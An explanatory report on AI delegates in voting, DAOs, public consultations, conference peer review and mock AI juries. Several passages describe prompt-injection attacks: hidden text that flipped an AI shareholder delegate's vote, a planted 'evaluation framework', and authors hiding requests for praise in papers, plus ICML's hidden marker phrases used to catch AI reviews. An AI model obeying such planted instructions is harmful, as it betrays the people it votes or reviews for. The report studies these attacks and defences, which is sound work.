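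## Votes: AI delegates in elections, companies and online organisations

A vote in a public election, like an oath, has to come from one particular person. In companies, though, most shareholders leave their votes to somebody else. In some online organisations, software already votes for members who have handed over their voting power.

### Public elections

In a public election, each voter has one vote and marks the ballot in private. Secrecy makes bribes and threats less useful. For example, an employer who pays workers to support a candidate cannot check how they voted. For the same reason, some US states forbid voters to photograph a marked ballot.

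An agent that cast someone's vote would probably leave a record of it. The voter could sell that record, and a controlling partner who knew the password could read it. The company running the agent might also learn how millions of its users had voted.

Election law allows human proxies only within narrow limits. US states generally don't allow them in public elections. In Great Britain, a voter who will be abroad on polling day, or who cannot get to the polling station because of work or a disability, may appoint another voter as a proxy. One proxy can normally act for two people, or for up to four if some of them are registered as overseas or forces voters. Proxies vote in secret, so nobody can check whether they followed instructions, but a dishonest proxy can misuse only a few votes. One company's AI agent could act for a million people, and a faulty update could change all their votes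 at once.

Disabled voters can get help without appointing a proxy. Under Section 208 of the US Voting Rights Act, voters who need help because of blindness, disability or difficulty with reading or writing may choose almost anyone to help them, except their employer or union. The helper reads out the names and marks the one the voter picks. Voting machines that read the ballot aloud through headphones do this without anyone else learning the choice. An AI agent could do the same job if it only read and marked the ballot and stored nothing.

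Many voters also want advice. California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions, and the official guide was 128 pages long. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall cites an estimate that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT for political advice. A voter might ask a chatbot what a water bond would cost, then what each side says about it, and finally how someone with the voter's values should vote. By then the voter may just be copying the chatbot's answers onto the ballot.

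A person who copies a chatbot's list of choices onto a ballot has legally voted. Election officials don't ask how voters reached their decisions, and people have long taken a party's or newspaper's recommendations into the booth. Copying the list gives nobody a second vote, and the chatbot's log doesn't prove what the voter marked. But if an election is supposed to collect citizens' own judgement, the chatbot has replaced that judgement instead of informing it. To enforce a law against this, officials would have to question voters about their reasons, which would be much worse than the problem.

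At a polling booth, voters at least have to mark the ballot paper themselves. Estonians can vote online with an ID card and PIN codes, and a voter who gave an AI agent access to both could in principle let it cast the vote too.

### Companies

Company shareholders usually get one vote per share. They elect directors and vote on executive pay, mergers and one another's proposals. Those who don't attend the meeting can appoint a proxy to vote for them. People who own shares through a pension or an investment fund rarely vote themselves, because the asset manager votes for them. The manager has a duty to vote in their interests.

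Large asset managers vote at thousands of shareholder meetings a year. Many rely on proxy advisers, firms that study the proposals and recommend how to vote. Two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of the market. Hall cites research suggesting that a recommendation from ISS might swing a vote by 20 percentage points.

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management arm cut its ties with both firms and turned to an internal AI system called Proxy IQ for votes at US companies. Braswell (2026) reports in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that the system manages the voting, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. Fortune (2026) calls JPMorgan's decision the first such move by a major asset manager. The decision came days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to investigate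 proxy advisers over their influence and alleged political agendas. JPMorgan planned to complete the change by the end of March, Banking Dive reports.

It is unclear how much the portfolio managers still decide. Braswell describes a system that advises them, but according to a company memo reported in ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, Proxy IQ covers all aspects of the US voting process. If each of 3,000 meetings has ten items, the system produces 30,000 recommendations, and people probably study only a fraction of them.

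Clients may not lose much from JPMorgan's use of AI in voting. Many asset managers already followed an outside adviser's recommendations, and JPMorgan owes its clients the same duty whichever adviser it uses. US funds also have to publish how they voted, so secrecy is not a concern. Hall writes that JPMorgan has deployed AI voting for $7 trillion, but Proxy IQ handles only votes at US companies. The $7 trillion is roughly everything JPMorgan manages for clients, including bonds and foreign shares.

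### Building a delegate and breaking it

JPMorgan has said little about how Proxy IQ works, so Hall built two AI delegates to see what such a system might do. For the first, a personal delegate, Hall worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write down a philosophy of corporate governance, which included a preference for transparency and a suspicion of concentrated power. The delegate then recommended voting against a real shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems, for the reasons Hall would have given.

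Hall then added a message to the proposal in characters that screens do not display but language models can read. The message falsely told AI advisers that large investors, ISS and Glass Lewis all supported the proposal, and instructed them to vote for it. The delegate changed its recommendation to a vote in favour. Hall notes that recent models often recognise hidden text as an attack, but that such attacks sometimes still work.

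The second delegate imitated ISS. Hall gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, a prompt containing ISS's principles and tested it on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right prompt, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. It was also harder to manipulate than a model without those principles. But Hall got it to reverse its position on a proposal that Disney report on its diversity programmes. Hall did this by adding a visible section, presented as an "evaluation framework", that described the subject as a priority for institutional investors.

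These results show that manipulation is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Hall chose the prompt that matched ISS well and reports no test of it on new proposals, so the 90% figure may be too high. A company would probably notice an evaluation framework for AI readers in the middle of a shareholder's proposal. Newer models may also resist both tricks better.

Even without an attack, agreement with ISS shifted noticeably when Hall made small changes to the prompt, such as emphasising "stakeholder accountability" instead of "long-term shareholder value". An asset manager that replaces ISS with software therefore still has to choose the principles, and whoever writes the prompt gains some of the influence that ISS had.

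Hall also worries about a few systems coming to control most votes. A campaigner today has to persuade many shareholders or their advisers. If three AI systems decided 80% of the votes, the campaigner could test different wordings on those three until one worked. Hall recommends that delegates ignore claims about who supports a proposal and warn the user when a small change of wording would reverse their recommendation. Hall treats AI as one adviser among several and does not plan to let the personal delegate vote unsupervised.

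### Agents that already vote in DAOs

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is an online body whose members vote with digital tokens, often on how to spend shared funds or change a piece of financial software. A member with more tokens has more votes. Turnout is often well below 10%, and a few large holders can decide the result. Members who don't want to follow every proposal can delegate their votes to someone else.

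On DeGov, a platform for running DAOs, that delegate can be software. DeGov's *Agent Delegate* (2025) explains that the DeGov Agent analyses proposals and votes automatically before the deadline. Once members click "Delegate" and approve the transaction, they no longer need to monitor proposals. Each DAO has only one DeGov Agent, which always appears first in the list of delegates.

This agent follows one agreed strategy and votes the same way for everyone who delegates to it, without learning what each member wants. If it were first on the list of delegates and members with 30% of the tokens chose it for that reason, it would become the kind of dominant voter that DAO members already complain about.

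In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed giving each user an "AI steward" that would be trained on the user's past actions and vote automatically, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*. He wanted to counter voter apathy and make DAOs less dependent on large token holders. Unlike a single shared agent, the stewards could disagree with one another, as their users do.

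BeTrueCore objects that a steward only interprets people's values, when people could express them directly. It promotes a rival voting system that nobody has built, but the objection is reasonable. A member who has always voted for higher spending may change their mind after the DAO loses half its money, and their past actions would not show this. However, BeTrueCore's own plan asks each participant for seven decisions a day, which would not help members who already ignore most votes.

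A project called Event Horizon has tested personal voting agents in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. The DAO lent the project voting power to share among small users. Each user gives an agent general instructions, and it votes on that basis until the user changes them. In an undated post on Arbitrum's forum, Event Horizon reports that users created more than 120 agents in the first couple of weeks, and that turnout in its pool rose from about 30 voters to over 100.

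Event Horizon can read every conversation between users and their agents, and can freeze agents if it suspects that one person controls them under many names. It introduced these powers after someone abused the pool. A personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, might catch duplicates without anyone reading the chats. Currently, the operator can see why people want to vote a certain way and can stop them. Users can appeal publicly, but Event Horizon calls access to the pool a privilege, not a right.

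### Matching the result and representing a person

In the largest test of an AI voter in DAOs, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025, *DAO-AI*) ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent considered the proposal, forum discussions, similar earlier proposals, market data and the voting so far, then chose an option. Its choice matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. Without the discussions or the running vote count, it still matched the result 91.7% of the time.

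Most of these votes were easy to predict, since the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. In 156 close votes, the agent matched the result only 54.2% of the time. For the close votes with two main options, the figure was 58.1%, not much better than a coin toss.

The researchers also checked how often the token price rose after a decision. On two-option proposals, it rose after 46% to 52% of the decisions the agent supported and 46% to 48% of those the members adopted. The agent and the members had mostly made the same choices, so the figures were almost certain to be similar.

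A more basic problem with using the 92.5% as evidence for AI delegates is that the agent represented no particular member. Its prompt told it to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth. An agent voting on a member's behalf makes an error if it supports a proposal the member opposes, even if most members support it. The study measures how well software predicts the winner, which is little evidence of how well it would represent members on the losing side.

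In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tested whether agents could represent individuals on household energy rather than voting. Twelve people in the UK answered a background survey, which an AI model turned into a description of each person. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description and compared their answers to three scenarios with their agent's. If the agent was badly wrong, it got more information and tried again. The participants and their agents then separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

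Ten of the twelve people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Results were more mixed in the new scenarios, where some agents agreed with their principals far more often than others. People sometimes chose a neutral answer, but the agents never did. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available, the agent was in favour and the person against. The people were thinking about needing the car urgently, while the agents focused on the electricity grid.

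Fell argues that helping to design an agent can make people trust it too much. Participants had seen it answer the test scenarios well, often after their own corrections, but never saw how it did on the new ones. They may also have liked the agent more because they had helped to make it, or taken general remarks about fairness as personal insight. Some preferred its answer to their own and changed their minds.

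The study was small, used only one AI model, and had no comparison group whose agents were made without their help, so it cannot prove that taking part caused the trust. Many people are also unfamiliar with energy tariffs, and their answers might have changed between the interview and the survey anyway. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt Event Horizon's assumption that users who keep their agent are satisfied with how accurately it represents them, since they may never have checked.

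### A thousand agents and ten voters

Event Horizon argues mainly from turnout, claiming that 1,000 agents representing 1,000 users with 95% accuracy are "clearly superior" to ten people who vote for themselves with perfect accuracy. Event Horizon did not measure the 95%. It is also unclear whether the claim would be true if that figure were right.

Suppose 1,000 members have one vote each, and each member's AI agent casts it for them. 520 members want to vote yes and 480 no, but each agent has a 5% chance of voting the wrong way. On average, 26 yes votes become no and 24 no votes become yes, so the expected result is 518 to 482. The errors nearly cancel out, and the yes side has less than a 1% chance of losing its majority because of them.

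Ten voters drawn at random from the same members would do much worse, producing a yes majority only about 43% of the time, a tie about 24% and a no majority about 33%. If the agents' errors are independent, Event Horizon is right by a wide margin.

If the agents still make 50 errors but all of them turn a yes into a no, the result is 470 to 530 and the minority wins, even though the agents are exactly as accurate as before. Just 21 such errors would reverse the result, so even 97.9% accuracy would not protect the majority. By comparison, the ten random voters would have had a 43% chance of producing the result the majority wanted.

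The argument therefore depends less on how many errors the agents make than on whether those errors favour the same side. They may often do so, as with agents that answer surveys, because many agents run on the same few models. In Fell's study, the errors about car charging all favoured the proposal. All the agents would also read the same proposal, so one misleading paragraph could fool hundreds of them.

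Average accuracy can also hide frequent errors on the votes that matter. An agent that is right 95% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time on routine spending but only 60% of the time on a bitter dispute about who controls the treasury. Before members rely on the average, somebody should ask a random sample of them how they would have voted, especially on close proposals, and publish how many errors the agents made and in which direction.

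The ten humans in the comparison are also unlikely to be a random sample. In a DAO, the people who still vote tend to be large token holders and paid delegates. They may understand the proposals better than most members but may also have different interests.

### Judgement and turnout

Event Horizon argues from the principle that there is "no inherent virtue in human action itself". On this view, a vote reports a preference, and it doesn't matter who delivers the report as long as it is accurate.

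In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that voters should decide what is best for the public, as a juror decides on a verdict, and not simply follow their own wishes. If he is right, an agent should not base its vote on what its principal likes. A landlord's agent may know that the landlord profits from rising rents, but the landlord might still vote for new housing after hearing a neighbour describe sleeping in a car.

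Voters can also change their minds during a campaign, which gives candidates a reason to argue with them. If most people's agents voted on preferences recorded months earlier, a public debate in the last week would change fewer votes. Hall worries that voters could become less informed and less engaged if they use AI to avoid thinking about politics.

Many voters fall short of Mill's standard. They vote for a familiar name, follow their party, or leave the bottom half of the ballot blank, and they don't lose their vote for it. It would be odd to accept a tired voter's guess but reject a careful recommendation from an agent that had read the whole voter guide.

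Low turnout already leaves some people unrepresented. A DAO member with a job and two children may have no time to read dozens of forum comments on every proposal, so people with more time or more tokens decide for them. Compared with not voting, an agent that votes for its principal's side 95% of the time and the other side 5% of the time gives the principal's side a net gain of 0.9 votes on average. On a yes-or-no question, any accuracy above 50% is better for the individual than not voting.

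That is a strong argument for agents in DAOs, where the rules don't require a person to vote and the alternative may be control by a handful of large holders. But many DAOs also require a minimum turnout, or quorum, before a proposal can pass, partly to make sure that enough members care about it. Agents that vote on everything would meet the quorum even if no member had heard of the proposal. An agent could instead prepare a vote and ask its principal to confirm it, at least for large payments and changes to the voting rules. Some members would not reply, but each confirmed vote would reflect a member's decision.

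The argument for AI delegates is much weaker in public elections. Governments can raise turnout with postal ballots, longer opening hours and shorter ballots, all of which leave the choice with the voter and keep it secret. Agents would also give a few companies the power to affect the result, and the losers would have good reason to distrust it.

### AI-written comments to regulators

Governments often invite the public to comment on a rule before they adopt it, but these comments are not votes. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments as US federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law on rulemaking does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. An agency should learn more from one beekeeper who explains how a pesticide rule would affect the hives than from 10,000 copies of the same letter. The agency loses nothing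 if the beekeeper dictates the facts and an agent turns them into clear English.

Large numbers of responses still attract press attention and suggest how much support a rule has, which can give organisations a reason to fake them. In 2026, a European Commission consultation on tobacco rules received about 88,000 responses in a month, when similar consultations usually get fewer than 1,000. The Dutch broadcasters Pointer and NOS analysed more than 65,000 of them and concluded that AI had written 22,500 (35%). According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), a campaign group's summary of the investigation, almost all of the AI-written responses came from one tool run by Philip Morris International.

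Philip Morris advertised the AI tool in tobacco shops under the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and mentioned its own name only in small print. Customers scanned a code, answered a few questions about their habits and chose the aspects of the rules that mattered to them. The tool then wrote a response in the first person for them to submit. Only one of the eleven aspects supported stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the customer had not selected. AI wrote roughly 71% of the responses from the Netherlands, according to Dutch News' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*.

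Philip Morris said that the campaign helped citizens take part. Its European president argued that calling such a tool manipulative meant questioning a legitimate side's right to be heard in the debate, Eunews (2026) reports. The defence has some merit, because many of these customers probably opposed the rules, and campaign groups have long given supporters letters to sign. But officials can recognise a form letter and treat it as part of one campaign, whereas these texts looked like the separate opinions of thousands of people, even though the company had chosen nearly all the arguments.

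Proof that each respondent was a real person would not have solved this, but it would have helped more in the UK's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping. The health department identified 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Almost all of the fraudulent responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Once officials excluded them, four out of five of the remaining respondents supported the restrictions, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

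The Commission could ask respondents whether a campaign's tool wrote their text, and group those responses together. It could also ask what they would add in their own words. On 7 August 2026, the Dutch advertising code committee ruled against Philip Morris's campaign because it broke the ban on tobacco advertising, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Netherlands* (2026). An airline or an environmental group could use the same kind of tool without breaking that ban.

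## Peer review: how ICML 2026 enforced its limits on AI

Anyone can respond to a public consultation, but the organisers of a scientific conference choose reviewers for their expertise and may have just four reviews of a paper to go on. In peer review, researchers who had no part in a study judge whether it is correct, new and important before a journal or conference publishes it. The work is almost always unpaid, and graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of it, as Verma (2026) explains in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

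The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest conferences in its field. Computer scientists publish full papers at conferences, and a paper at ICML can count for as much as one in a good journal. The 2026 conference received 24,661 papers, almost four times as many as in 2023 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). In March 2026 the organisers rejected 497 of these papers without considering their merit, because an author of each had used AI to review other people's papers after agreeing not to.

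### Authors who owe reviews

ICML expects authors to review in return for having their own work reviewed. With some exemptions, authors must name one qualified author of each paper as its reciprocal reviewer, and anyone with four or more papers must help in some role, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*. ICML told reviewers to expect five or six papers each and did not let anyone ask for fewer.

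ICML published the penalty for neglecting this duty before reviewing began. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, if reviewers break the AI policy, ICML may reject every paper they co-authored, "regardless of the merit of the submission".

### Policy A and Policy B

ICML banned AI from reviewing altogether in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, the organisers contacted 500 past reviewers to ask which policy they preferred, and 74 replied. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred a rule that allowed some help. The percentages are rough because so few people replied, but opinion was split, so the organisers had little reason to impose one rule on everybody.

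ICML 2026 had two policies on AI use in peer review. Policy A prohibited reviewers from using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, at any stage of reviewing. Policy B allowed reviewers to use LLMs to understand the paper and related research and to polish their reviews, but they still had to judge the paper themselves.

Suppose a paper depends on a theorem that the reviewer only half remembers. Under Policy B, the reviewer could give the paper to a chatbot that did not train on users' data and ask it to explain the theorem and look for earlier work on the same problem. ICML did not allow reviewers to ask the chatbot to summarise the paper or say what was wrong with it. The reviewer had to write the summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and the questions for the authors without the chatbot, which could then tidy up the English.

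The organisers banned summaries because they wanted a human to assess the paper. They allowed polishing partly because about 40% of the reviewers surveyed said a ban on writing help would hamper them. The resulting rule is similar to the one for exam scribes, who may help with the writing but not the answer.

Authors could require Policy A for their paper, and did so for 29.4% of papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred A, 33.9% preferred B and 49.9% would accept either. The organisers then assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed, and assigned A to nobody who strongly preferred B. Anyone who required A as an author had to be willing to follow it as a reviewer.

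### Marker phrases

To find violations, the organisers adapted a method from Rao, Kumar and colleagues' *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025). They drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, then hid text in the paper's file telling any language model that read it to use both phrases in its review. If both appeared in a review by someone under Policy A, that person had almost certainly given the paper to a model. A human checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

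The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under Policy A. Ordinary AI-text detectors are much less reliable for this purpose. They classify text by its style and often label a human's review as AI-written if a model has polished it.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the organisers found violations in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. These came from 506 reviewers, 51 of whom had violations in more than half of their reviews. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews, removed the 51 reviewers from the pool, and deleted the rest of those reviewers' reviews.

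The 497 rejected papers belonged to 398 reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 reviewers caught were not the reciprocal reviewer for any paper still under consideration. The organisers originally linked the rejections to all 506 reviewers in their announcement, and corrected it on 26 March.

### What the counts leave out

A marker phrase shows that a model read the paper and contributed to the review, but not how much the reviewer relied on the model. A reviewer who read the paper twice and rejected half of the model's points could have received the same penalty as one who read nothing. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

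The organisers also expected to catch only some of the most careless cases, so 1% is not an estimate of how common AI use was. In an anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran in July, 165 of 732 reviewers under Policy A (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The marker phrases had caught only about 5% of the reviewers under that policy. But fewer than one in ten reviewers answered the survey, top-rated reviewers were overrepresented, and the organisers did not invite those they had already caught.

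Reviewers admitted more violations under Policy B, even though it permitted some uses of AI. Of 425 reviewers, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Some had been unsure what the policy allowed. For example, the policy didn't mention checking technical correctness, and 40.7% of the reviewers under B had used AI for that.

### Reviews under the two policies

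The organisers also used the two policies for an experiment. They took the papers whose authors had allowed Policy B, moved a random 1,686 of them to Policy A, and left the other 15,191 under B. Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in the results:

| | Moved to Policy A | Left under Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
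| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, rated reviews written under Policy B slightly higher. But they tended to rate longer reviews higher in general, and adjusting for length halved the difference. A second comparison used 940 papers that each had reviews from people randomly assigned to Policy A and to Policy B. In this comparison the difference in quality disappeared, though the reviews under Policy B were still a little longer.

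The experiment compares two rules, and many reviewers broke the one they were given. The rules still affected behaviour. The detector Pangram classified 48.2% of the sampled reviews as human-written when the reviewer had been randomly assigned to rule A, compared with 35.4% for rule B. Several of the researchers had also run the conference, but they had no obvious interest in finding so many violations.

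Equal acceptance rates don't show that the same papers got in. Two groups of reviewers could each accept 27 of the same 100 papers, with only ten accepted by both. The results are still some evidence against the strongest claims on both sides, because the ban did not make reviews noticeably worse and limited permission did not make reviewers noticeably more generous.

### Hidden text and trust

ICML forbids authors to hide instructions for AI in their papers, which some had tried. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that papers with lead authors from 14 institutions contained invisible requests for a positive review. In the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), one author defended the practice as a response to unfair AI-written rejections. ICML compares hidden instructions to a bribe, which is misconduct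 to offer even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it.

The organisers' own hidden text asked for two odd phrases rather than a better score, so it gave no paper an advantage, but some researchers still object to it. After the NeurIPS conference used similar text in 2026, the computer scientist Sören Auer wrote that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that Auer had at first rejected a paper because its authors seemed to have planted the text. Auer withdrew that objection to the paper after finding the same text in a second one. NeurIPS says it told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but some of them may never have asked about it.

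Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and one of the method's inventors, says researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot. ICML's organisers had announced in December that they would use automated tools to look for AI use, though they did not describe this method.

Checking reviewers is not in itself an insult. Few honest exam candidates take it personally when an invigilator watches them, but they can see the invigilator. A conference could similarly tell reviewers that papers may contain hidden checks, without saying what the checks are. This would also keep reviewers from blaming authors for the hidden text.

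### Co-authors and overworked reviewers

ICML 2026 may reject a doctoral student's paper, however good it is, if the co-author serving as its reciprocal reviewer submits a chatbot-written review of someone else's paper.

The organisers argue that a paper's authors jointly owe the conference a review and knew the penalty. In their post on the new rules, Agarwal and colleagues also urge heads of research groups to work closely with their co-authors, and warn them that they may lose papers over abuse they knew nothing about. That penalty is reasonable when the abuse is in a paper they signed, but harder to defend when it is in a review, because reviewers have to keep other people's papers confidential, and the student had no proper way to check what the colleague was doing.

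The organisers say they rejected a paper only if its own reciprocal reviewer had broken the rule, although they could have rejected everything that person had co-authored. Some reviewers in the survey suggested banning offenders from submitting for several years instead. That would be fairer to the student, and future colleagues could decide whether to work with someone under a ban.

Another complaint is that the organisers punished people for a problem the conference had helped to create. In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht calls the check a "sting operation" and argues that reviewing on this scale is already meaningless. He expects that adding rules will make reviewing more mechanical, and so easier to hand to AI. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that reviewers get too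 much of the blame because they are the most visible part of the system.

Many reviewers who admitted inappropriate use mentioned their workload. Area chairs, who supervise reviewers, were busy too. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, the blogger leimao describes having to find time for the role at weekends. The organisers offered free registration to the best 25% of reviewers and discouraged authors from splitting one study into many papers. Reviewers who expected to need AI help could also have asked for Policy B, although it didn't allow the shortcuts that would have saved the most time. Overload is a good reason to give people fewer papers, but it doesn't excuse a reviewer who accepted a ban and then ignored it.

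### Disclosure at ICLR

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine-learning conference, relied on disclosure in 2026, requiring reviewers to report any use of a language model and holding them responsible for whatever they submitted. It treated authors' hidden requests for praise as attempted collusion, and if such a request worked, it also held the reviewer responsible.

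ICLR used AI detectors only to decide which reviews its area chairs should examine. It promised to act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references, and offending reviewers could have their own papers rejected. Pangram's developers estimated that AI had entirely written 21% of ICLR's reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The estimate doesn't show how many of those reviewers had disclosed their use of AI.

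If a model writes an accurate review, and the reviewer checks every line, discloses the model's role and keeps the paper confidential, the reviewer has apparently met ICLR's requirements but would have broken both of ICML's policies. ICLR's rule mainly protects authors from bad reviews, while ICML's policies also protect their expectation that a particular expert has formed an opinion of the paper. People in a court case or arbitration expect the same of the person deciding it.

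ICLR's rule has a practical advantage because anyone can check whether a reference exists. But a plausible review by someone who never opened the paper could easily pass.

### A specific agreement and a permitted alternative

ICML's reviewers had a rule written for this exact situation, whereas Amazon's customers accept long general terms that few read, and many exam rules date from before AI agents existed. The reviewers had first stated a preference, and the reviewing site showed them their policy next to every paper. The organisers therefore only had to show that a reviewer had broken the agreement, without interpreting an old text or proving that the review was bad.

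Reviewers were only partly free to choose their policy. Reciprocal reviewers had to review for their paper to stay in the conference, and authors who wanted no AI used in reviewing their own paper had to accept Policy A themselves. Half of the reviewers had said that either policy was fine, so the organisers decided for them. The 486 reviewers whom area chairs recruited late in the process all had to follow Policy A. Even so, most of the reviewers under the ban had a real chance to ask for a different policy, which students and shoppers seldom get.

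NeurIPS bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, but it is testing a language model built into its reviewing site. In its 2026 experiment, it randomly assigns participating reviewers, for each paper, to work without AI, to use the model freely, or to use it with more guidance. A built-in tool can keep papers confidential and, if reviewers consent, record what they ask it. Those records could show whether a reviewer asked for an explanation of a theorem or for a verdict on the paper, which ICML's marker phrases could not.

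## Juries and arbitration: the University of North Carolina mock trial

On 24 October 2025, the law school of the University of North Carolina (UNC) held a mock robbery trial with three AI models as the jury. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok unanimously acquitted the defendant. The organisers had based the trial on a real case in which a judge convicted the defendant.

Everyone in the courtroom knew that software would give the verdict. A human juror, judge or arbitrator could instead ask a chatbot for the decision and present it as their own, as some of ICML's reviewers did with their reviews. If a court or arbitration body openly appoints an AI system, the parties can object beforehand, or refuse if the process needs their consent. If a person secretly lets a chatbot decide, the parties can challenge this only afterwards, and only if they find out.

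### The trial of Henry Justus

Joseph Kennedy, a law professor, adapted the trial from a juvenile case he had once defended. According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), the fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a 17-year-old Black student at a school where 10% of the students were Black. Another student had demanded money from Victor Fehler, a white 15-year-old, while Justus stood behind him. The jury had to decide whether Justus was helping with the robbery or just happened to be there. Fehler described a "menacing" stare and said he would have had a chance to run if Justus had not been there. Justus denied moving towards Fehler or knowing anything about the robbery.

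Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and a data librarian converted their speech to text and fed it to the models during the trial. ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, because Fehler had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Grok was "torn". Claude favoured acquittal, because standing nearby and reacting ambiguously under stress did not prove shared intent. After the models exchanged views for several rounds, ChatGPT and Grok adopted Claude's position. The deliberation took nearly 13 minutes, according to Cade in *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*.

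UNC School of Law's *Law School Students to Argue Before Jury of AI Programs* (2025) explains that the organisers set the trial in 2036, under an imaginary law that had replaced human jurors with AI to reduce bias and errors of reasoning. Kennedy wanted people to consider how accurate, unbiased and efficient such a system would be, and whether the public would accept its verdicts as legitimate. Kennedy opposes AI jurors in criminal cases, arguing that people want and need other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake.

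### What the transcript left out

The models received only the words in the transcript. If Fehler had hesitated for five seconds before answering, the transcript might have shown only the answer. Annabelle Rice, the student prosecutor, told Cade about paying attention to tone of voice and body language during the trial, but the models on the jury received neither.

Human jurors may use this kind of information. An instruction on the Iowa State Bar Association's website lists a witness's appearance and conduct among the things jurors may consider when deciding whom to believe. Such information could have mattered here, since much of the prosecution's case was about the defendant's size and where he stood.

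It is less clear that seeing the witnesses would have made the verdict more accurate. In a 2006 review of lie-detection experiments, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly judged whether someone was lying only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The transcript did not hide the defendant's race either, because the defence argued that racial assumptions had affected Fehler's account. Some newer models can process sound and video, so a later experiment could give them more of what a juror sees and hears.

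### Why one case cannot settle which verdict was right

UNC School of Law contrasts the acquittal with "consistent human convictions", but it documents only one conviction, which the state's Court of Appeals upheld. That ruling was not a second verdict, because an appeals court generally looks for legal errors and does not decide again who is telling the truth.

The real case also had a judge instead of a jury, and different people testified. The results could differ because of the student actors, the missing sights and sounds, the models' reasoning or a mistake by the judge. Even proof that the real teenager had joined in the robbery would not make the acquittal wrong, because a jury has to acquit if the prosecution has not proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

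A better test would show one recorded trial to many human juries and run the models on it many times. The researchers could then change only the defendant's race and count how often the verdict changed. This would measure bias even if nobody knew the correct verdict.

Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel after the trial, noticed that models had reported confidence scores of about 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. If 0.55 is the probability of guilt, a juror should acquit, because 55% is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kotzen doubts that the models were applying that standard, although nobody established what the scores meant.

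### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider, has offered what it calls an AI arbitrator since November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, so there are no live witnesses whose behaviour the software could miss. If either party refuses to use it, the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration.

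The parties first submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises these, and the parties can correct the summaries, according to the American Arbitration Association (AAA) page *AI Arbitrator*. The software then analyses the main issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the analysis and give feedback. Finally, the software drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. The AAA trained the software on its own past construction awards, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

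Despite the product's name, a human makes the final decision. But the parties see neither the software's analysis of the issues nor its draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator revised the draft heavily or signed it after a brief review. An arbitrator who starts from a finished argument may also find it harder to think of another answer. The AAA could reduce this concern by showing the parties the draft once the case is over.

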